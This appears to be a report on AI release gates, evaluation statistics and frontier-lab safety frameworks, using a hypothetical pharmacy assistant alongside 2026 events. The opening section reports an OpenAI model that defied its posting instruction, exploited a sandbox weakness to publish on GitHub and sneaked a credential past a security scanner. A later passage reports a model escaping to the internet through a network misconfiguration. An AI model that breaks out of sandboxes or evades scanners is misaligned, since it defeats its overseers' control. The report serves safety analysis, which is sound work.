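In 2026 OpenAI stopped using one of its models internally after failures that its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited group of staff were using it under monitoring.

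In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. In another case, the model got a login credential past a security scanner and openly said it was trying to get around the scanner.

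The company's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a forbidden result. Tests designed for models that work on shorter tasks can miss such behaviour for the same reason that tests with short conversations can miss a model forgetting an earlier mention of warfarin.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited internal access.

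This is a good example of reopening a decision, but the published evidence doesn't show how safe the repaired system is. OpenAI gives no failure rates, and it notes that the model doesn't always repeat an action in a replay. It rated every action the safeguards missed as low-severity. One was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out.

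Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards and had continued tuning them to interrupt users less often. This tuning is reasonable, since people ignore a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. But under the pharmacy's triggers, each adjustment would count as a changed setting, and testers would have to repeat the incident tests. They would also need new tests, because passing a test built from past incidents shows only that the developers have fixed known failures.

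### When the test itself expires

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model must write a code change, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

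OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some of the automated tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected code that worked. Others checked for functions that nobody had asked the model to write.

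The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that a strong model often failed. But those 82 problems alone are 16.4% of the set. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

Models had also probably seen some of the problems in training, since the problems came from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three reproduced the original programmers' solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do this.

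The faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, while the leaked solutions make it look more capable. A company should worry most about the leak if it uses the score to show that a model is reliable, and about the faulty tests if it uses a low score to rule out a dangerous capability. When both faults are present, nobody can tell from the score alone how capable the model is.

The software that runs a test can also change. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade to Epoch's test setup in February 2026. A higher score after an upgrade may come from the new setup, so a gate should compare both versions of the AI system on the same setup.

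OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that set too. A gate that relies on a public test should therefore include a date for checking the test as well as the system. The pharmacy has an advantage because it can keep its questions private and draw new ones from recent conversations.

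### What happens on expiry

When a result expires, the chain can withdraw version B automatically, reduce access to it, or keep it in service during a review. Suppose the review takes two weeks, during which patients would normally start about 92,000 conversations.

| Response during the review | Dangerous answers at a true rate of 0.02% | At 0.1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B stays in full service | 18 | 92 | 462 |
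| Version B gets 10% of conversations | 2 | 9 | 46 |
| The chain withdraws version B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts only version B's answers. Patients who get version A or a pharmacist instead will still receive some bad advice, and some patients may get no advice at all.

Automatic withdrawal protects patients even if nobody is paying attention. It also gives the developers a reason to start the new tests before the old result expires. But it removes a good system after a false alarm, and it can make people reluctant to raise any alarm. If a third dangerous answer takes the assistant offline, a grader may feel pressure to classify a doubtful dose as safe.

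If the chain knows where the problem is, it can narrow access and keep most of the benefit. For example, it can send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist while version B answers the rest. If nobody knows the cause, the chain can only cap version B's traffic, which doesn't make version B safer for the patients who still get it.

Keeping a system in service makes sense when its gate result is old but nothing suggests greater danger. Without a deadline, however, people can ignore the expiry date. The chain could allow 14 days for a review after the 180 days, then withdraw the system automatically.

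The response should depend on the trigger. If the weekly sample contains six dangerous answers, the chain should withdraw the system. If the product team wants to add a tool, the chain can keep it switched off until testers have examined it. If someone changes the prompt without authorisation, the chain should restore the tested prompt.

A government can also end a release that the developer wanted to continue. Anthropic had to take its Fable model offline after the US government intervened, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, although the authorities had reportedly raised no objections when Anthropic announced the planned release. Businesses that depend on someone else's model therefore need a fallback.

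### Making withdrawal practicable

Withdrawal is much easier if only a few people use the new version. In a staged rollout, the chain might give version B 1% of conversations for a month, then 10%, and then all of them. The first stage produces 2,000 conversations, and pharmacists can review every one. If the true rate of dangerous advice is 0.5%, about ten of them will contain it, almost certainly enough to set off an alarm at three. In full service, the same version would give 1,000 dangerous answers a month.

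The first stage would probably miss a version just above the limit, so the 10% stage should last at least four weeks. If pharmacists review 2,000 of its conversations each week, they have a 79% chance of detecting a rate of 0.1% in that time. About 18 patients would get dangerous advice, compared with about 185 in full service.

Frontier developers also release models in stages. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and The Decoder reports that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal to external use.

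The chain can return to version A quickly only if it keeps version A running and its staff practise the switch. Version A must still work with the current medicines database, and its own approval must still be valid. If version A doesn't recognise new medicines, the chain may need to give out a pharmacist's phone number instead. Switching back also doesn't undo what a later version did, so if that version had ordered the wrong repeat prescriptions, staff would still have to find and cancel them. Expiry offers little protection once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because the developer can't recall the copies.

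On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company's central "Control Room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. The pharmacy's switch should likewise sit outside version B's software.

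### Approving changes in advance

If every change required the full gate, developers might put off useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for authorisation, then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance.

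The plan has three parts: a list of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the protocol's pass criteria in advance. The protocol also covers monitoring in real use and criteria for returning to an earlier version, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

The FDA's 2024 edition illustrates the limits with a hypothetical device that warns staff when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its ability to detect instability must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. Because the manufacturer compares every update with the original, small losses can't add up unnoticed as they did over the pharmacy's five releases.

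In another scenario, retraining unexpectedly enables the same device to predict instability before it starts. Although this is an improvement, the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. An update that fails the plan's criteria is also outside the authorisation, and selling it would generally be illegal.

The pharmacy could write a similar plan for weekly updates to its medicines database. After each update, testers would ask 100 questions about the medicines whose entries had changed, and any dangerous answer would stop the update. They would also check that the rate of ordinary errors stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the rate for version B as first approved. The plan would not cover a new underlying model or permission to order prescriptions, so either change would go through the full gate.

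Few manufacturers have used the FDA's arrangement so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers looked for four elements, including a way to notify users, and found all four reported for 72% of the plans. Dabek and colleagues think there must be barriers that nobody has identified yet. One could be that many developers can't predict their future changes well enough to describe them in advance, which would be a bigger problem for a general-purpose model than for a device with one task.

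### Keeping the argument up to date

A change control plan covers changes the developers expect. For unexpected changes, the chain needs to know which evidence its approval depends on. A safety case, like the one Waymo prepares, can show this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context.

Version B's safety case might be that serious injuries stay within the board's limit because dangerous advice occurs in at most 0.1% of answers, pharmacists stop 90% of it, and patients start no more than 200,000 conversations a month. Each part is measured separately, so if a test with planted answers shows that pharmacists stop only 80%, reviewers can see which part has failed. The limit on dangerous advice then has to fall to 0.05%, and 2,995 clean cases are no longer enough to support the release.

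Safety engineers call a safety case dynamic if monitoring data continually update it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists difficulties including too much incoming evidence, the complexity of revising the argument automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. The pharmacy can avoid much of this with a short argument and a few measurements that staff update once a month. A frontier developer must handle far more risks and evidence.

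### When review becomes routine

All these triggers risk making reviews so frequent that they become a formality. If the developers edit the prompt 20 times a month and each edit requires 250 hours of grading, the chain needs about 30 full-time pharmacists for the grading alone. It is more likely to sign the forms without doing the work. Too many alarms have the same effect. If the chain ran ten separate weekly alarms, each with a 0.8% chance of going off when the rate is acceptable, it would get about four false alarms a year.

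Dussert proposes having software check the system continuously. A model enters service after tests and human approval, and is quarantined if its behaviour drifts. This could catch changes between reviews, but the automatic judges in Dussert's test performed poorly. Four small language models assessed 49 labelled examples, and their agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Judges like these could flag conversations for pharmacists to read, but they should not be used to renew an approval.

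The amount of review should match the change. A corrected spelling mistake in the greeting needs only a short automated test, a database update can follow the change control plan, and a new model needs the full gate. Small edits can add up, so the chain can also require a full test after every tenth edit or after 180 days, whichever comes first.

A seemingly harmless edit could still make version B dangerous. For instance, a new instruction to keep answers short could cause it to omit warnings about interactions. The weekly sample may catch that, but only after some patients have received the advice, so any edit that could affect medical content should go through more than the short test, even if it changes only one sentence.

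Twenty renewals in a row may mean that version B is still safe, or that the reviewers have stopped reading closely. To test the reviewers, the evaluation team could submit a version with a known fault once or twice a year and block it from reaching patients. The fault might be lost access to interaction warnings, for example. If the reviewers approve that version, the team should reopen the reviewers' recent renewals.

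## A complete gate applied to three release candidates

The pharmacy chain can now fill in all ten parts of its gate record. The entries are invented or calculated from invented figures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | With the prompts, medicines database and filters that patients will use, the new version gives dangerous medical advice in at most 0.1% of its answers |
| Decision owner | The chief pharmacist or her named deputy |
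| Comparator | The fixed limit for dangerous advice; version A, on the same questions, for ordinary errors |
| Limit | Dangerous advice: 0.1% overall and 1% in each slice. Ordinary errors: less than 0.5 percentage points above version A, and never above 3%. Average answer time: 3.0 seconds |
| Minimum sample | 6,300 random conversations, with at most two dangerous answers; 2,470 of the same questions for the comparison with version A |
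| Slices | Ten, each with at least 473 cases of its own and at most one dangerous answer: Spanish; children; Spanish questions about children; pregnancy; kidney disease; doses; interactions; a condition or medicine mentioned earlier; more than 20 messages; disguised requests for a lethal dose |
| Hard or soft | Dangerous advice is hard, overall and in each slice. Ordinary errors, speed, helpfulness and cost are soft |
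| Action on failure | Too many dangerous answers in a complete sample: block. Missing results or too few cases: hold. Version A stays in service either way |
| Exception route | The chair of the medical board may waive a soft criterion for 30 days. Nobody may waive a hard gate |
| Expiry triggers | 90 days, or the first trigger on the chain's list, such as a changed prompt, three dangerous answers in a weekly sample or one serious injury |

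A first approval lasts 90 days instead of 180 because nobody has yet seen the new version in full use.

The pharmacists have to grade up to 13,500 answers, which takes up to 1,125 hours, or a month's work for about seven of them. The gate still often stops good versions. A version with a 0.02% rate of dangerous advice and as many ordinary errors as version A passes the overall test 87% of the time, all ten slices 96% and the comparison 80%. If the results are independent, it passes all three about two thirds of the time. Doubling the comparison to 4,940 questions would raise the chance of passing all three to about 81% and add 206 hours of grading.

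*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a rule of the same form for regulators. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate, and a system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below that limit. The paper's measuring tools cover random disturbances and exclude deliberate attacks, so such a certificate would not replace the pharmacy's slice for disguised requests.

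### The three candidates

Suppose the developers submit three candidates, B1, B2 and B3, at different times.

| Result | Limit | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over version A on the weighted aggregate | None | 2.8 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Dangerous answers in 6,300 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Observed rate | – | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Upper bound | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.08% | Just under 0.1% |
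| Cases in the smallest slice | 473 | 473 | 40 | 473 |
| Most dangerous answers in any slice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper bound on the increase in ordinary errors | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Average answer time | 3.0 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Decision | – | Block | Hold | Release with a 30-day exception |

If the three candidates were competing for a single launch, each would have to give at most two dangerous answers in about 7,750 cases to keep the total risk of error at 5%.

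**B1**'s true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 0.17%, which would mean about 330 a month. The product team will probably still argue that B1 has passed, because it has the best weighted score and its observed rate is below the limit.

Five dangerous answers don't prove that B1 is over the limit either. That would take 12, so the evidence alone would justify only a hold. But more testing is unlikely to settle the question with a reasonable amount of grading. If B1 kept producing dangerous answers at 0.08%, the upper bound would not fall to 0.1% until the pharmacists had graded about 70,000 answers, which would take about 5,800 hours. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing control software trained by reinforcement learning, also describes how the required sample grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Under the chain's record, a failed full-size test therefore counts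 as a block.

> I am blocking B1. It gave five dangerous answers in 6,300, so its true rate could be as high as 0.17%. Its gains in helpfulness and speed cannot offset that. The developers may submit a repaired version, which we will test on new questions.

Repairing the five faults may not be enough. A standard method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next answer will be dangerous in a way not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of cases. If B1's five dangerous answers had five different causes, the estimate is 5 ÷ 6,300, or 0.08%, the same as the observed rate. Fixing all five would then leave B1 about as dangerous as before. If all five came from one missing interaction warning, a single repair might remove most of the danger.

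*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a release procedure that limits the chance of a new kind of failure. The procedure needs a reliable way to recognise failures, so it can't account for dangerous answers that the graders miss.

**B2** gave only one dangerous answer, but the testers had collected just 40 Spanish questions about children. B2 answered all 40 safely. The random sample would contain about 60 more, but a total of about 100 is still far too few.

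> I am holding B2 because we have tested only 40 of the 473 Spanish questions about children that the gate requires. The evaluation team will test the other 433 within two weeks, and I will decide on the day I receive the results.

Resolving this hold takes little time or work. Parents ask about 460 such questions a week, so the missing 433 can be collected in about a week, and grading them takes 36 hours. The extra cases don't give B2 a second chance, because the plan required 473 from the start and 40 safe answers could never have counted as a pass.

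If the missing cases took months to collect, the chief pharmacist could release B2 without this slice, but that would require building and testing a filter. That work is hardly worth doing to avoid a two-week delay.

**B3** passes every hard gate and fails only the limit on response time. The chair of the medical board has approved the exception for slow answers, with emergency and pharmacist phone numbers on the screen while patients wait.

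> I am releasing B3 for 90 days because it passed every hard gate, with two dangerous answers in 6,300. It takes 3.4 seconds to answer instead of 3.0, which the chair of the medical board has permitted for 30 days. After that, the software will restore version A unless B3 meets the limit or the chair has renewed the exception.

The chain releases B3, which gave two dangerous answers, and holds B2, which gave one, because it knows too little about how B2 would answer Spanish-speaking parents. Staff may find this strange, and B2 may well be the safer version overall.

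The note for B3 needs both end dates because the approval can outlast the exception. Similarly, an IRS template letter for approving information systems authorises a system for three years under stated conditions, and the responsible official can change the end date if concern about the system's security grows.

### What changes when one part is missing

Removing a single part of the record can reverse a decision even though every test result stays the same.

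| Record | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Block | Hold | Release with exception |
| No upper bound | **Release** | Hold | Release with exception |
| No slice minimum | Block | **Release** | Release with exception |
| Comparator chosen after the results | **Release** | Hold | **Release without exception** |

Without the upper bound, the chain would compare the observed rate with 0.1% and accept up to six dangerous answers in 6,300. B1, which had five, would pass. A version exactly at the limit would pass 56% of the time instead of 5%, and one with a rate of 0.15%, or 300 dangerous answers a month, would still pass 17% of the time. The upper bound is easy to omit. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting test results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

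Without the slice minimum, B2's 40 safe answers would count as a pass. Suppose a version gives dangerous advice in 4% of its answers to Spanish questions about children and in 0.02% of all others. With one failure allowed, it would pass that slice 52% of the time on 40 cases, but almost never on 473. The overall test is a poor substitute for the minimum, because this version would pass it 27% of the time. It would pass both the 40-case slice test and the overall test about one time in seven.

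Choosing the comparator afterwards can be the hardest fault to notice because the calculations may all be correct. The product team could compare B1 with the rival chain's assistant, which gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of answers. B1's upper bound is lower, at 0.17%, so the team could report with 95% confidence that B1 is safer than the rival assistant. If the rival assistant also takes five seconds to answer, B3 would no longer look slow. B3 would then need no exception, and patients would lose the phone numbers that came with the exception.

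The rival's figure may also be unreliable. If it comes from one dangerous answer in 500, the true rate could be as low as 0.01%, far below B1's observed rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that baselines be statistically robust. The figure's age also matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have sometimes compared their models' general capabilities with outdated scores from competitors.

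### Reviewing another organisation's gate

Some outside reviewers now work inside the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Most other reviewers have only a published report, and usually no second measurement to check it against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time.

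The most useful figures to request are the exact numbers of cases and failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave both. With both, a reviewer can estimate the upper bound on the failure rate without statistical software. For zero, one, two or three failures, the bound is about 3.0, 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 divided by the number of independent cases.

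The reviewer should next establish when the organisation wrote its rule. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether a report states which results would have contradicted its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. They also ask how much time people had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone disagreed. Their checklist assesses the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a clear account of a bad test. A missing answer doesn't prove that the gate is bad, but the reviewer should treat it as a hold and ask for the evidence.

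| Question for the organisation | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which exact system did you test, and is it the one that users get? | The report names only the underlying model |
| When did you set the limit, and how much harm does it allow each month? | The limit first appears alongside the results |
| How many independent cases and failures were there, and what is the upper bound? | The report gives only a percentage |
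| What did you compare the system with, and when did you choose it? | The comparator is old, weak or different from last time |
| Which slice had the fewest cases? | The report gives only an average |
| Who checked the grader, and on what kind of answers? | Nobody compared its grades with human judgments in this field |
| Which kinds of failure could your test not have revealed? | The answer is "none" |
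| Who could have stopped the release, and did that person gain from the launch? | The head of product decided, or nobody can name the owner |
| Which exceptions are in force, and when does each one end? | The same exception keeps being renewed |
| What would end this approval tomorrow? | The only trigger is "significant change" |

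## What frontier developers and laws have committed to

The same questions apply to the documents in which frontier developers describe their own gates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation of its approach and says the newer one applies parts of it to specific regulations.

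### OpenAI's two frameworks

| Part of a gate record | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The same, with oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland for the EU |
| Comparator | The tools of 2021 for biological and chemical weapons; OpenAI's researchers in 2024 for AI research | The tools of 2021 for biological and chemical weapons |
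| Limit | "High" and "Critical" capability, mostly in words | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, in words |
| Minimum sample | None | None |
| Slices | A separate finding for each dangerous capability | A separate finding for each risk |
| Hard or soft | Hard in form: no release at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Hard in form: no release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
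| Action on failure | More safeguards, a narrower release or more tests; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | More safeguards, or no release |
| Exception route | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system with weaker ones | None |
| Expiry triggers | A significant change in the system or its use; a yearly review of the framework | Changed capabilities, riskier use or a serious incident; a check every six months |

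Neither framework sets a minimum sample size. This matters less for capabilities than it did at the pharmacy, because one successful attack on a well-defended system can show that a model is capable of such an attack. Safeguards, however, have failure rates. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but gives no values. If a monitor's threshold were a miss rate of at most 1% of misuse attempts, testers would need 299 attempts without a miss to support the claim that the monitor meets it.

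Almost the only number in the capability limits concerns AI research. A model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several months" means three, about three new generations would appear before anyone could confirm that a model had crossed the limit. The framework also has an earlier indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no number for it.

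The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could help cause 500 deaths therefore meets only the newer definition, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

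An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for each release that the Preparedness Framework covers. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. These options resemble the pharmacy's release, hold and block. But the chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the company's leadership can decide without the group. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", so it can't delay an urgent decision forever, but a missing recommendation also doesn't hold a release. A committee of the board can review decisions afterwards, and the board can reverse them.

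In a November 2026 post, OpenAI describes staged safety reviews with a different emphasis at each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's own behaviour. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

### The other companies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also relies on descriptions of dangerous capabilities, called critical capability levels. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. Once a model has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch and, for some capabilities that speed up AI research, also before large-scale internal use.

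Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. A risk report can explain a release decision in much more detail than a table of thresholds can, but it is a weaker gate if the company decides how much risk is acceptable while writing the report.

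*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

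Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks. If the pharmacy left out its tolerable risk, it would have a limit on dangerous advice but not the board's figure of one serious injury a month.

The scores are based on documents, so they don't show whether a company follows its published framework or does careful work it hasn't published. They also assume that AI companies should manage risk as older industries do. Some developers would dispute this because they have no record of past accidents from which to estimate probabilities. But a company can decide how much harm it would accept before it knows how likely that harm is, so lacking such a record is a poor reason not to set a risk tolerance.

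### "Unable to rule out" and "holistic judgment"

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. The pharmacy's upper bound allows for uncertainty in much the same way, but the consequence is different. Crossing a threshold at OpenAI calls for stronger safeguards and doesn't by itself stop a release.

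Under the same framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This is consistent with the passage about caution, but how cautious the decision is depends on that judgment. The pharmacy specified that at most two dangerous answers in 6,300 would rule out a rate above 0.1%. OpenAI's frameworks contain no comparable definition, so one evaluator could conclude that a model lacks a capability after ten failed attempts to elicit it, while another might want a thousand. The sentence about caution also describes past practice, and OpenAI doesn't promise to do the same every time.

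There are good reasons to let people judge. Tests can turn out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did, and a mechanical rule would keep applying the faulty score. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it counted cheating that applying a fixed limit would still have required judgment. OpenAI also treats the result of any attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better methods may reveal more later. A rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. With the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the expert testers' impressions were a better guide than the numbers.

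That case is also an argument against relying on judgment, because a judgment overrode the testers. The people who decide usually know which answer would allow the launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision and also answers for the company's growth. An outsider can check whether 0.17% is below 0.1%, but not whether somebody properly weighed the "totality of available evidence". Judgments can also drift from one release to the next, as they did with the O-rings.

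A gate can keep most of the benefit by letting people use their judgment to stop a version that passed, but not to release one that failed. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the pharmacy's tests, and the chief pharmacist recognises and stops half of the unsafe versions that pass. Then 2.5% of unsafe versions reach patients. If she may also release versions that failed, and does so for one in ten of the unsafe ones, another 9.5% get through, for a total of 12%. These figures are invented, but most versions that fail a good test are unsafe, so even occasional overrides do a lot of damage.

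Under a one-way rule, a reviewer can stop a version that passed the tests but can't approve one that failed. She will also stop some good versions. If a good version passes the tests 87% of the time and she wrongly stops one in ten of the good versions that pass, 78% of good versions get through. For a frontier developer, a one-way rule would mean that experts can declare a model dangerous despite low scores, but can't declare it safe after it has exceeded a score fixed in advance, unless they first show that the test was faulty.

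### How OpenAI handled Astra

The Preparedness Framework is strictest about Critical capabilities. A model has Critical cyber capability if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had no model with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one.

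On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical.

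Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some Astra training and tests already met the new standards, while many other workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. The changes caused significant costs and delays.

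OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. The company released the model that month with additional safeguards.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads it, because the framework doesn't define when a standard has been specified. If the August security requirements count as the "specified" safeguards, the company was free to continue any work that met them. If they were provisional, and if being unable to rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold counts as crossing it, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra altogether. The expected update also came too late, since OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August and then designated Astra under the old one.

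OpenAI still stopped work that it wanted to do and accepted the delay, so its compliance was far from empty. But it wrote the Critical standard after it already had a model that needed one. The pharmacy would be in the same position if it decided how many dangerous answers to allow after seeing version B's test results.

One of the August rules leaves much less room for interpretation. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the pharmacy's hold, this rule leads to a stop when evidence is missing. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

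By the end of September OpenAI wanted to extend such gates to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This makes sense because models can do harm before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still developing the framework for them.

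### Anthropic's pledge and its pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The February 2026 rewrite removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause for this reason without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

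The argument has the same strength and weakness as the one for judging releases by marginal risk. A pause by one company may achieve little, but the condition removes the duty to stop during a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If three companies were level and all had this policy, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. Anthropic's old pledge no longer required it to hold back. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident or safety risk had prompted the six-week delay. The company is using the time to move staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect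 its models against theft.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that more than 100 employees moved from capability teams and that Anthropic fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures show effort, but the number of repaired flaws is weak evidence of how many remain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow it instead.

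The episode shows that a company can pause without having pledged to. A pledge still has value, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no rule to hold it to. A frontier developer's pause would be easier to trust if, like a hold at the pharmacy, it came with a list of the missing evidence and a date for the next decision.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so commercial pressure might have been expected to prevent such a pause. However, one day's trading doesn't show that investors would accept a delay of a year.

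Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on their successors. This covers internal use, which a pause on general release does not. But unless the company also specifies what it must find out during the 14 days, the wait is a delay rather than a gate, because the model can be used on the fifteenth day even if testing is unfinished.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

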